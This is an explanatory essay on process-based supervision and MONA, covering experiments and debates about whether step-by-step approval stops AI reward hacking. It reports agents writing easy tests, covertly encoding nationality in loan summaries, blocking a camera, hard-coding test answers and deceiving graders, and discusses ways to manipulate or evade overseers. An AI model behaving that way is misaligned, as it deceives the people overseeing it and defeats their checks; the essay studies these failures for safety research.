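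Over ten runs, the ordinary agents learned to write easy tests. They scored well on those and badly on a more thorough set that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the held-back ones. They also tried writing easy tests during training, but this never earned them extra reward. The setting was somewhat artificial, because Flash was already so good at such problems that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

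The second setting was the loan task. Another copy of Flash read each summary and penalised references to nationality, including indirect ones. The decision then earned +1 if it was correct and −1 if it wasn't. With cash flow right 70% of the time, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An agent that uses nationality can be right every time, for an average score of 1. In five runs, ordinary RL raised the average score well above 0.4, although the monitor imposed almost no penalties. MONA agents reached about 0.4 with equally small penalties. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

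The Welsh teacher's application shows how the ordinary agents conveyed nationality through tone. Her summary described her finances favourably and called teaching a stable profession. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary warned of an "extremely low margin" between income and expenses and suggested checking her employment history. Neither summary mentioned nationality, but the difference in tone was enough for the decision step to accept one application and reject the other.

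The third setting was a small game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in gives +1, and any other move gives −0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can get two boxes into the hole if it first uses a box to block the camera's view. The researchers based approval on the reward that a player who only ever pushes in one box could expect after each move. Blocking the camera doesn't help that player, so the blocking move received no approval.

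An agent with a horizon of one step behaved as intended. As the researchers lengthened the horizon towards the full 50 steps, agents increasingly blocked the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made short-sighted agents less competent, but a range of medium horizons still produced the intended behaviour. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said this range was roughly 5 to 15 steps and that the errors had done much less harm than he expected.

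Both groups had the same feedback, so the ordinary agents also had step-by-step supervision, and it didn't stop them. In ordinary RL, step scores encourage a process that both looks good and leads to a high final reward, and a disguised hack does both. According to Lindner, people who train reasoning models now typically use "process supervision" to mean rewarding individual steps while still optimising their sum. Claim (b) gives no reason to think such a system is safe.

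The experiments are less conclusive about why MONA worked. Filan asked why a MONA agent wouldn't write easy tests, since a grader that scores only correctness should rate them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the two would earn similar rewards, but he expected that the model wouldn't start out writing trivial tests and that training wouldn't push it towards them. He also suspected that the Flash grader gave thorough tests higher scores despite its instructions. The team didn't test a grader that rewarded correctness alone. MONA may therefore have worked partly because the grader favored thorough tests and the model didn't start out writing trivial ones. An agent that did start out writing them might have continued.

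Filan had a similar doubt about the loans. Under MONA, the decision step still earns reward for accuracy, so if summaries of Welsh and English applicants happened to differ slightly, that step could learn to use the difference. Lindner guessed that stronger training might cause this, although an accidental leak is more likely with one bit of information than with a complicated secret. Each application also had only perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and the model could repeat nearly all of them. A useful summary of forty subsidiaries has to leave most things out, so MONA would need an overseer who could tell whether the summary kept the right things.

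### Why step approvals shouldn't be added up

In the loan and coding tasks, adding up the scores caused trouble because the reward for the second step encouraged a bad first step. Adding up approvals can also fail because each approval includes an estimate of future benefits. An agent that maximises the total can therefore collect approval for preparing to do something and never do it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses this kind of failure. It doesn't discuss MONA, but its example shows why it matters that each action receives only its own score. An agent moves between a waiting state, a stepping stone and a goal. For the human, each visit to the stepping stone has a reward of −1, and the goal has a large reward M. At the stepping stone, the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. There it has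 only a small chance ε of leaving at each step.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1%. The agent's best strategy is to keep moving. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The value of a state is the extra future reward the human can expect from being there instead of in the waiting state, if the agent behaves as well as possible.

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
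| Waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 |

The stepping stone has a high value because the goal comes next. Suppose an overseer scores each move by the value of the state it leads to. At the stepping stone, moving on scores 19.8 and staying scores 18.6. An agent that picks the higher-scoring move goes on to the goal, as the human wants, but an agent that maximises its total score over time stays and collects 18.6 at every step, because a round trip would average only about 0.4. The human then loses 1 per step indefinitely, which is the worst possible result.

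Marklund and colleagues prove that a much smaller mistake is enough if M is large and ε is small. With the numbers above, a reward of 1 instead of −1 at the stepping stone would be enough. They also show that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mistake, since people often choose something because of what it will lead to. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on such a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. It needed the ladder to fetch a key, but the reward was already high on the top rung.

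An AI therapist could fail in the same way. Human therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer. A system that learned from their transcripts might value the one-minute exercise for its own sake. Since a cured patient would no longer need the exercise, the system would maximise the number of exercises by never letting the patient progress beyond one minute. An overseer who approved one exercise at a time, and could see that the patient had already done it fifty times, would have no reason to approve it again.

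Overseers could instead score each action by its advantage, meaning how far it falls short of the best available action. In the example, moving on scores 0 and staying scores about −1.2, so the agent no longer gains by repeating. Marklund and colleagues note that optimising the sum of exact advantages preserves the best behaviour. But they cite experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents did badly when the scores only approximated advantages, as scores from real overseers would.

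### Byrnes on what does the work

Before the MONA experiments, Steven Byrnes (2023) tried to work out in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* why supervising steps should make a system safer. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, had explained his own version of the idea to Byrnes, who at first found it unconvincing. In Byrnes's example, an AI has to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. It thinks, prints "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches", then thinks again and prints another step. Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that nobody can see, even though the steps look like a process. From this angle, Byrnes wrote, "calling it 'process-based' is almost a shell game".

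After a long exchange with Karnofsky, he concluded that the safety comes from three other features of the arrangement:

- While the AI thinks, it is in a "box" with no internet access and no contact with people.
- From time to time, auditors stop it before it carries out a proposed step and judge how reasonable the step looks.
- The resulting training signal changes only what the AI did since its previous step, so it never passes through actions in the real world and their consequences.

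Supervision still counts as process-based in Karnofsky's sense if the AI brainstorms for five hours in ways that no human can interpret and then proposes sending an email. Byrnes contrasted this version with Ought's, which limits how much opaque processing happens between steps. He asked whether MONA was the same idea he had described, and one of its authors said it was and traced the idea to Paul Christiano.

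The arrangement addresses the danger that an AI might gain a little influence or money unnoticed, do better at its task as a result, and so earn reward for doing the same again more boldly. Byrnes thought process-based supervision prevented this, but he accepted that it would also train the AI to make its proposals look better than they were and to manipulate auditors into scoring them highly. Karnofsky answered that inflating a score is not the kind of behaviour that leads to an AI escaping control, and Byrnes was inclined to agree.

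Karnofsky thought this might be enough, or close to it, but Byrnes remained worried about an AI that behaves well throughout training and then suddenly acts on goals of its own. Good brainstorming requires planning, self-knowledge and a model of how the auditors think, and an AI could use the same abilities to begin a harmful plan with its next printout. Byrnes also expected the method to reduce capability so much that a powerful AI trained this way might achieve nothing significant. He based this prediction on his view that future systems will learn by reinforcement somewhat as human brains do, and acknowledged that it might not apply to language models.

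### What the method gives up and what it leaves open

The MONA paper acknowledges most of these limits. The method does nothing about single-step reward hacking. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation and fewer chances to reach situations that no human has seen. They also think these hacks are more likely to be useless than dangerous.

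Single-step hacking has become a more practical concern since then. In early 2025, one of the MONA authors wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that often hard-code answers to tests and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes after being told not to. An agent that can do this within one step will also do it under MONA, unless the overseer penalizes it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore claims only that myopic training narrows the scope for such failures, and accepts that a very powerful agent can still exploit approval.

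Lindner advised using the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. A research agent might work for an hour, instead of a day, before anyone judges its approach. Better oversight would make longer steps safe, so he pictured MONA working together with amplified oversight. The officer's assistants would then score steps and help establish how long a step they can reliably score.

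A second drawback is reduced capability, since a MONA agent will almost by definition get less of the reward that developers can measure. The size of the loss depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval MONA finds the best possible behaviour. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step.

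The researchers gave AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of what MONA would probably miss. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, even though human players wouldn't have chosen it. He thought looking about ten moves ahead would be enough to show the merit of many surprising AI moves. He suggested training a Go system on a good amateur's approval to find out how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and expected such an agent could become significantly superhuman. He compared this to his own ability to recognise a great research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of.

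Early results were less encouraging when *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* repeated the box-pushing experiment with a learned model supplying the approval. In small pilot runs with the best learned overseer, the agent showed no observed reward hacking but completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when approval came from exact calculation. A learned overseer can therefore prevent reward hacking while its approval is still too inaccurate to teach the agent the task.

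Everyday chatbots already learn in roughly this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate single responses, and training raises those ratings without giving credit for how the user's life goes afterwards. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the researchers, notes the similarity and says that MONA can add a limited amount of optimisation against rewards from the environment.

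Nor does MONA guarantee that a multi-step hack won't happen. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which looking further ahead makes an agent do worse. Lindner described it with rewards roughly like these:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9 and takes the lower one. A myopic agent can therefore reach a distant reward by luck, including one from a hack whose first step happened to look good. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, but because of it they could not prove that MONA rules out hacks.

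The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates. A model may already have goals from earlier training, or acquire goals that differ from its reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about its own situation and chooses a step that commits its future selves to a plan. MONA wouldn't reward this step but might not prevent it, so Byrnes's worry about sudden misbehaviour applies to MONA too.

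### When a step makes sense to a machine

The researchers describe MONA as learning only plans that humans predict to be good. In their coding and loan experiments, though, copies of Flash made the predictions, and the agent was also Flash. Lindner defended this as a reasonable imitation of people, who can't grade tests perfectly but sense that ten nearly identical ones are odd. The experiments therefore support the case for AI overseers quite directly, since MONA prevented the multi-step hacks without any human following the steps. But in these experiments, a step that "makes sense to the overseer" is only one that Flash scores highly before anyone knows the result.

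With ten short tests, a person can check whether Flash's scores are sensible. The officer can't do this for the shipping group, and she can't tell from an assistant's score of 0.93 what earned it. The model will learn to write whatever kind of summary gets 0.93. If the assistant gives higher scores to summaries that mention audited accounts, the officer will get a lot of them, which may be harmless. It would be worse if the assistant gave higher scores to something that also helped a bad plan succeed.

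In the interview, Filan said that could happen when an overseer foresees that a step will lead to high rewards but not how it will do so. An overseer who can't foresee the rewards won't approve the step because of them, and one who also sees the underhand way of getting them will refuse. Filan borrowed an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI shows its overseer the first paragraph of a book. The overseer correctly predicts that the book will sell and approves, without realising that it will sell because it is skilful propaganda.

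Lindner thought people would rarely be in this position, because someone who can predict an outcome that well usually has some idea of how it will happen. This is less reassuring for an AI judge, which may predict accurately from patterns that neither it nor anyone else can describe. Farquhar and colleagues themselves warn about handing approval to a predictor more powerful than the overseer. Even without seeing any results, such a judge might give its highest scores to summaries that leak nationality, because it expects them to lead to accurate decisions.

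One commenter on the researchers' announcement suggested keeping a person involved. Two AI debaters would argue about which of two possible next steps was better until the person was convinced, and a judge model would learn from the person's choices. The person would rate a leap they couldn't follow below several smaller steps, even if the leap was correct. This would bring back much of claim (a), but it would also limit the system to what people can understand. Without such a person, the officer has to hope that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to what makes a bad plan succeed. They were unrelated in the box-pushing game because the researchers had added them at random. Lindner called random errors a fairly benign case and thought that systematic ones could cause more trouble.

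## The view that an opaque judge brings outcome supervision back

A judge can favour a bad plan without making any mistakes. If it correctly predicts that revealing an applicant's nationality in a summary will make loan decisions more accurate, then even without seeing any results, it will favour the same summaries that training on results would.

Some researchers conclude that approval from an opaque judge is outcome supervision in another form. The MONA researchers themselves supplied part of the argument.

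### Handing the judgment to a better predictor

Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval by how safe they expect each to be. In the safest, the overseer works out how she would finish the task herself and approves a step if it would help her do so. This restricts the agent a lot, because she has to be able to come up with the whole plan. In a looser method, she estimates how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. She can then approve plans she couldn't have made, as long as she sees why each step helps. The researchers expect this method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their coding and loan experiments.

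The overseer can allow still more strategies by handing either judgment to someone who predicts better than she does. She might commission a research team or open a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to what happens and the price serves as a forecast. The agent's plans then have to make sense to the predictor. The overseer has what economists call a principal-agent problem, because she depends on someone who knows more than she does and may have different goals.

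Farquhar and colleagues show how this could go wrong with the loans. The overseer uses a market to forecast the reward each summary will lead to. Some traders notice the applicant's nationality hidden in a summary, expect an accurate decision and bid up the price, but don't point out that the lender would object. The overseer sees the high price and gives the summary high approval, which trains the model to hide nationality in its summaries.

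This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The traders were paid to forecast the reward, and they did it well. The overseer never learned what they knew about the hidden code, because a price can't convey it. She could write a different contract, perhaps one that pays out if an auditor later finds the summary fair, but she would then rely on the auditor to spot the code.

A loan officer working alone might have been safer, because she would probably have missed the code, and she can't reward a trick for benefits she doesn't foresee. A more perceptive judge removes that protection, so it needs to object to the tricks it detects, and it can't do that through a score alone.

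In the post announcing their method, Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval. A reader replied that they wouldn't use a market as the overseer, because it might favour a strategy that no single person understood, or traders might correctly guess that the steps would produce whatever counted as a good outcome without knowing how. The reader thought this would bring back much the same problem as passing rewards back from the future. One of the researchers pointed to the paper's discussion of markets and agreed that it is no longer accurate to say individual humans understand the strategy when a market is the overseer.

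That gives up claim (a), that a human understands each step. The reader's second possibility threatens claim (b) too, because a trader who only has to guess the outcome will favour whatever produces it. A language model that returns a score of 0.93 puts the officer in much the same position as the market does, except that with the market she could hire one of the traders and ask what they had noticed.

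Delegating may also make a person or system a less effective check. Another reader of the announcement suggested letting a trusted but weaker model make the decisions and rewarding a stronger model only for advice the weaker one approved. Someone replied that if developers also train the weaker model to do well at the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and stop constraining it. A loan officer whose bonus depends on good results could likewise learn to accept whatever a model suggests.

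### When approval predicts the score

The principal-agent argument does not show how often a judge's interests will diverge from the overseer's. A mathematical argument shows that, in one case, an accurate judge must reward the same behaviour that training on results would reward.

It uses the action value, written Q, which is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, provided the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

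Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the measured reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is an action available there, and γ (the discount) and E (the average) are as before.

Nothing follows the last step of a task, so Q there is just the reward for that step, and the action with the highest Q is the one with the highest reward. One step earlier, Q is an action's own reward plus the most the agent can then expect from the last step, so picking the highest Q gives the highest expected total over both steps. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the task. An agent that takes the highest-Q action at every step, without looking further ahead, therefore earns as much on average as any agent could.

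Suppose a judge scores each step by estimating Q, and developers train each step only on its own score. This training is perfectly myopic, but if the estimates are accurate, the policy that maximizes the step scores also maximizes the measured reward, which is the goal of outcome supervision.

The proof that MONA finds the best possible behaviour when approval is perfect relies on the same fact. In the proof, perfect approval equals the value of the next state under the best behaviour, so immediate reward plus approval equals Q. But "best" means best according to the measured reward, and developers would use MONA when they don't trust that reward. If a two-step hack gets more measured reward than honest work, training with perfect approval teaches the agent the hack.

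The incentive theorem from the previous section still holds. The agent is rewarded only for the effects the judge predicts its summary will have, not for its actual effects. If the judge is accurate, though, predicted and actual effects are the same on average. An imperfect judge still gives some protection that outcome supervision doesn't, though less as its predictions improve, because training on results can find hacks that nobody predicted, while the judge rewards only hacks whose benefits it predicts.

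In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo extended the argument to every kind of approval. Take any rule M(s, a) that assigns approval to actions. It is the Q of some reward, which can be worked out as follows:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

Suppose an officer approves a summary at 0.9, and the best decision available after it would get 0.7. With no discounting, the formula gives the summary a reward of 0.2 and the decision a reward of 0.7, which add up to the officer's 0.9 approval of the summary. An agent that maximises total reward therefore chooses the same summary as one that maximises approval at each step. Ngo concluded that training each step separately makes no inherent difference to whether an agent learns dangerous long-term behaviour.

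The argument has two limits. Ngo acknowledged that it assumes the agent can't influence the training setup. An agent that could raise its later rewards by tampering with the setup would have a reason to work towards that under ordinary RL, but much less reason under myopic training. Ngo doubted that agents would discover such tampering by accident. A commenter pointed out the other limit, which is that the formula may produce a reward that depends on the action itself. If rewards can depend only on outcomes, some approval rules have no equivalent. For example, an officer might mark a summary down because it contains a code, however well the loan turns out.

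So approval can differ from outcome supervision only if it reflects something other than the predicted result. Ngo doubted that approval good enough to train a capable agent would meet this condition.

### Are small errors in approval less dangerous?

Ngo argued that an overseer who never sees results has to foresee every mechanism she wants the agent to learn, so she may need to be much more intelligent than the agent. He thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if people had needed to understand the advantages of each of its moves before training it to make them. An overseer with that much foresight would be predicting consequences and rewarding the good ones, which Ngo thought was little safer than looking at the consequences themselves.

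Ngo's main example was the book-writing AI from the previous section. It writes one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges the first by predicting the paragraphs that will follow. If her prediction is detailed enough, she in effect reads the propaganda in her head, it sways her, and she approves the paragraph that begins it. If her prediction is too vague to sway her, it is also too vague for judging many useful plans. To train an agent to build a rocket, she would have to recognise, months ahead, why it needed particular nuts and bolts. Ngo thought it possible but unlikely that an overseer could predict in enough detail to judge plans for a rocket without also predicting propaganda in enough detail to be swayed by it. Filan (2025) put the argument to David Lindner and described the overseer as being "reward hacked in our heads".

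Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied soon after Ngo made the argument. He accepted that advance judgment takes a lot of work and that myopic training needn't produce an agent that thinks only about the short term. He still defended such training, arguing that small errors in a reward can give an agent an incentive to cause a catastrophe, while small errors in approval probably won't. For most simple rewards, an agent can earn more by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, even if nobody wanted that. Approval encourages these things only if the overseer thinks they are right. Shah gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to drive in circles for points, which a person approving individual actions would not have approved.

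Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If its overseer approves actions according to how many berries she expects them to produce, the agent will learn to do whatever produces more berries, including gaining power. Shah said the overseer would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that a reward could penalise this equally well if the overseer was equally able to notice it. He added that even if most approval rules were safe, that would be no advantage unless some of the safe ones described the behaviour people wanted.

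Shah and Ngo traced much of their disagreement to whether people can approve an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people do this all the time. For example, most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he didn't think they usually reach that view by predicting what would happen. Ngo thought people judge mainly by outcomes, especially when an agent proposes something new. Shah agreed that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences, but he expected amplification or debate to keep the overseer more intelligent than the agent.

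His reply therefore assumes an overseer who is more capable than the agent, can see how a plan is meant to work, and will refuse some plans she expects to succeed. Lindner made a similar assumption in the interview with Filan. He expected the first step of a hack to look strange for the task. Even an overseer who couldn't say what was wrong would see no reason to reward it above an ordinary step, and a slightly lower score is enough for training to favour the ordinary one.

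An opaque judge may be more capable than the agent and still lack the other two qualities. If it only forecasts the measured score, it will rate a strange step as good whenever the step is likely to raise that score. Shah's comparison between small errors in approval and small errors in reward then no longer helps, because an accurate forecast of a flawed reward reproduces the reward's flaws, so even a judge that forecasts without error could approve the hack.

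Another participant in the discussion added that approval seemed unlikely to produce a dangerous plan, because many separate judgments would all have to favor it. Ngo replied that the judgments aren't separate if the overseer bases each one on the same expected outcome. This objection is stronger when the overseer is a single predictive model, because a model that estimates Q gives scores that fit together into one plan for raising the measured reward, whereas a person's approvals may be inconsistent from one day to another.

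Shah and Ngo also disagreed about when to give approval. Shah at first saw no problem in letting the overseer watch the whole sequence of actions and then approve each one separately. Ngo objected that an agent could use its early actions to make a later state look wonderful, and the overseer would then approve all of them. Farquhar and colleagues later ruled out approval in hindsight of this kind, which suggests that Ngo's objection had merit.

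### Capable, faithful and readable

So far the judge has been opaque because of how it was built, but a contributor to a forum discussion of process supervision argued that opacity may be unavoidable for the most capable systems. Developers want a system's written reasoning to support superhuman performance, to record accurately what produced the answer, and to be readable. The contributor thought they could have any two but not all three.

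| What developers keep | What they get |
|---|---|
| Capability and faithfulness | A true record that people can't fully follow |
| Faithfulness and readability | A true record of reasoning limited to ideas people can follow |
| Capability and readability | A clear story that isn't how the system reached its answer |

The main example was chess endgame tables, databases that give the correct move for every position with only a few pieces left. A commentator can say that the rook needs to get into play, but no such remark explains why one move wins and a similar one draws. The true reason is the whole calculation, and there are far too many positions for a short explanation to cover. The contributor also noted that researchers have found some human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system, but much of how it represents a position doesn't seem to match any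 of them.

As Go systems improved, they chose the same moves as human experts more and more often, then less often once they had surpassed the experts. If reasoning follows the same pattern, it may become easier for people to read as a system approaches human ability and harder once the system exceeds it. Experience with today's readable steps would then be a poor guide to the steps of later systems.

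The loan officer's assistant may give her a clear explanation that isn't what produced its score. She would understand and approve the explanation, but the step would pass because of whatever did produce the score. Or the assistant may report that its grounds are too complex for her to follow, and then she can only check how often it has been right. She would then trust it for the same kind of reason people trust a system with good final scores.

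The endgame table is an extreme case, which the contributor offered as an illustration, not a proof. People can describe far more of the structure in accounts and loans than in arbitrary chess positions. They can also sometimes confirm an answer without understanding how it was found. In the same discussion, someone replied that developers could give up superhuman capability for now. A system of roughly human ability with faithful, readable reasoning might be safer than current practice and still do much useful safety research. The trade-off is serious mainly for people who want to use step-by-step approval to build systems that far exceed human judgment.

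### One choice between two summaries

An invented example shows how these arguments differ. A model can write an honest summary or one that contains a hidden code for nationality. The loan decision gets a measured score of 0.7 with the honest summary and 1.0 with the coded one. Writing a summary earns no immediate reward, so under myopic training only the overseer's approval counts.

| Who approves the summary | Honest | Coded | Summary that training favours |
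|---|---|---|---|
| A human, judging in advance | 0.7 | 0.4 | Honest |
| A judge that predicts the measured score | 0.7 | 1.0 | Coded |
| A human whose assistant exposes the code | 0.7 | 0 | Honest |

The unaided human misses the code but gives the second summary 0.4 because its tone seems wrong for the facts. The predicting judge predicts how the code will affect the decision and scores the summary accordingly, so myopic training favours the coded summary, as outcome supervision would. The assistant in the last row detects just as much as the judge, but it shows the human what it has found, and she rejects the summary outright.

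A less accurate judge would have been safer here, even though people normally look for accuracy in a judge. If it had predicted that the coded summary would lead to a score of only 0.6, training would have favoured the honest one. Once an improved version predicts a score above 0.7 for the coded summary, training favours that one instead.

The human also doesn't have to defer completely for the hack to win. Suppose she takes a weighted average of her own score and the judge's, with weight w on the judge. The honest summary still gets 0.7, and the coded one gets

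0.4 × (1 − w) + 1.0 × w = 0.4 + 0.6w

This exceeds 0.7 whenever w is more than one half. An officer who gives the judge 60% of the weight approves the honest summary at 0.7 and the coded one at 0.76. Training therefore rewards the code even though she read both summaries and disliked the coded one.

### Judges that predict something else

The judge in the second row fails because it predicts the measured score, but a judge can assess something else. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using AI approvers that look for virtues in the reasoning, in the style of constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. Such an approver might check whether the summary would read the same if the applicant were English instead of Welsh. It would then mark the coded summary down even though the code makes decisions more accurate. If nobody could understand the approver's reasons,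 claim (a) would still fail, but claim (b) could hold.

Even a judge that predicts reward may be safe, depending on whose later actions the prediction is based on. In the box-pushing game, approval was based on a player who only ever pushes one box in. A similar judge of loan summaries would predict how well a fair-minded officer would decide after reading each one. That judge might still be unsafe, since a slanted summary could sway a fair-minded officer too.

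There is little evidence yet on how learned judges of this kind behave. The learned overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* used one model to estimate the chance that the agent would do the intended task and another to estimate the chance that it would hack. Its approval was the first estimate minus the second, so it penalised expected hacking instead of simply predicting reward. The agent never hacked, but it also rarely finished the task, so the result is weak evidence about what a more competent agent would do. The experiment used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The second model also needed examples of the hack to learn from, which a developer worried about unknown hacks wouldn't have.

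Judging steps also keeps an advantage over judging results, whatever the judge predicts, because the developers still choose how much an agent can do before its next assessment. Shorter steps give the agent fewer ways to trick the overseer. A commenter on the MONA announcement thought it was clearly easier to win a person's approval dishonestly for the result of a task lasting weeks than for a single step. An agent assessed every hour, even by an opaque judge, therefore has less opportunity to trick the overseer than one scored only at the end of the month.

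Short steps limit the damage any one step can do, but steps that look harmless can add up to harm. The loan task has only two steps, a summary of a few lines and a yes-or-no answer, and the hack fits easily into both.

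## What happens when step approval is learned from results

A step judge can learn to predict results even if it has never seen one. Many step judges are tied to results more directly, because developers calculate their training labels from final answers. Their approval is then outcome-derived, meaning that a step scores well because similar steps led to good results, whether or not anyone would find the step reasonable.

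Researchers who want to withhold outcomes from the overseer think that learning step labels from results removes the protection of process supervision. Those who distrust opaque judges see these labels as outcome supervision with more frequent scores. Developers who use the labels mostly want to train a good step judge without paying people to read hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Scoring a step by what follows it

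Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human step labels with a calculation. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program judges a move by sampling ways the game might continue. Their procedure has five stages:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution that a model has written in steps.
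2. Cut the solution off after the step that needs a label.
3. Have another model, the completer, finish the solution several times from that point.
4. Compare each final answer with the known one.
5. Turn the count into a label. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one reaches it and 0 if none does.

A step can be labelled without anyone reading it. Wang and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each step and used the fraction that reached the right answer as a soft label, so a step gets 0.75 if six of the eight do.

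Take the problem about the man who goes out three times a day, changes his mask twice each time, and needs some number of masks for two days. The correct answer is 12. Suppose a completer continues from four possible steps, with these invented counts:

| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| He uses 6 a day and there are 2 days in a day, so multiply by 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
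| Let m be the total, and write an equation for m | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| He uses 3 + 2 = 5 masks a day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The statement about days is false, but it prompts the completer to multiply six by two, which happens to be right. Setting up an equation is sound, but this completer is bad at equations. The false step therefore scores three times as high as the sound one. The hard label is the same for both. *ReARTeR* (2025) trains a step judge for systems that look things up while reasoning, and it counts a step as good if more than half of the continuations succeed. That rule would accept the false step and reject the equation.

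The labels do help models get answers right. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a reward model on the hard labels, which were simpler to use. They used its step scores to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when a reward model scored only whole solutions. On the harder MATH problems, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with whole-solution scoring.

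### Why a bad step can score well

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues judged 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time. With more continuations, agreement fell, which they attributed to bad steps that got good labels. A small calculation shows how this happens. If the completer recovers from a certain bad step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is

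1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% with four continuations

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% with eight

Soft labels avoid this problem, and in the same check they moved closer to the human judgments as the number of continuations grew. But extra continuations only improve the estimate of how often the completer succeeds. If it succeeds 75% of the time after the false statement about days, the label will approach 0.75.

Wang and colleagues print one solution as a success for their judge, although it contains a wrong step that the judge scored at 0.85. In the problem, a sequence starts at 18 and changes by the same amount, d, each time, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution gives the sum of the first six as 108 + 30d, when the correct sum is 108 + 15d, yet it still reaches the correct final answer of −18. The mistake needn't affect the answer, because if the two sums are equal, the seventh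 term must be zero whatever the first six add up to.

The label also depends on which model completes the solution. When Wang and colleagues removed the test questions from a completer's training data, its labels agreed much less with human labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports the same sensitivity and tries to correct for "reflection-induced overestimation", in which a completer revisits earlier steps and corrects a wrong one, which then gets credit for the corrected answer. Better completers may make this worse, because one that could always recover would label every step 1, however bad the step was.

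In mathematics, unsound steps mostly score well by accident, but in the loan task, a continuation label would reward a summary for hinting at nationality, because the hint makes decisions more accurate.

### How developers train step judges now

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups step labels by whether they come from people, automatic methods or a combination of the two. Human labels are the most faithful but the most expensive, so developers often use a small set of them to guide automatic labelling on a larger scale. *FreePRM* (2025) divides the automatic methods into those that infer step labels from final results and those that ask a language model to criticise each step.

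Another method, which takes less compute than sampling continuations, is to copy the verdict on the final answer onto every step and let the judge learn from many solutions which steps tend to precede success. According to *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), this makes better use of the data but gives less accurate estimates. PRIME, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, has no separate labelling stage. It derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the judge on new attempts by the model being trained.

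*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a judge that writes out its thinking, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only the prediction, but developers then use the marks as step labels. The method assumes that a judge often has to check the steps properly to predict the result, so training will favour judges that do. This is plausible for a proof or a calculation, but a judge of loan decisions could use the tone of a summary to predict whether a decision is correct, without checking whether the summary is fair.

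Asking a model to criticise the steps can avoid the need for known answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its verdicts to train a step judge. The judge's standard then comes from what that language model has learned to treat as correct. This standard may be closer to soundness than a success rate is, but the method doesn't establish what the language model's verdicts are based on.

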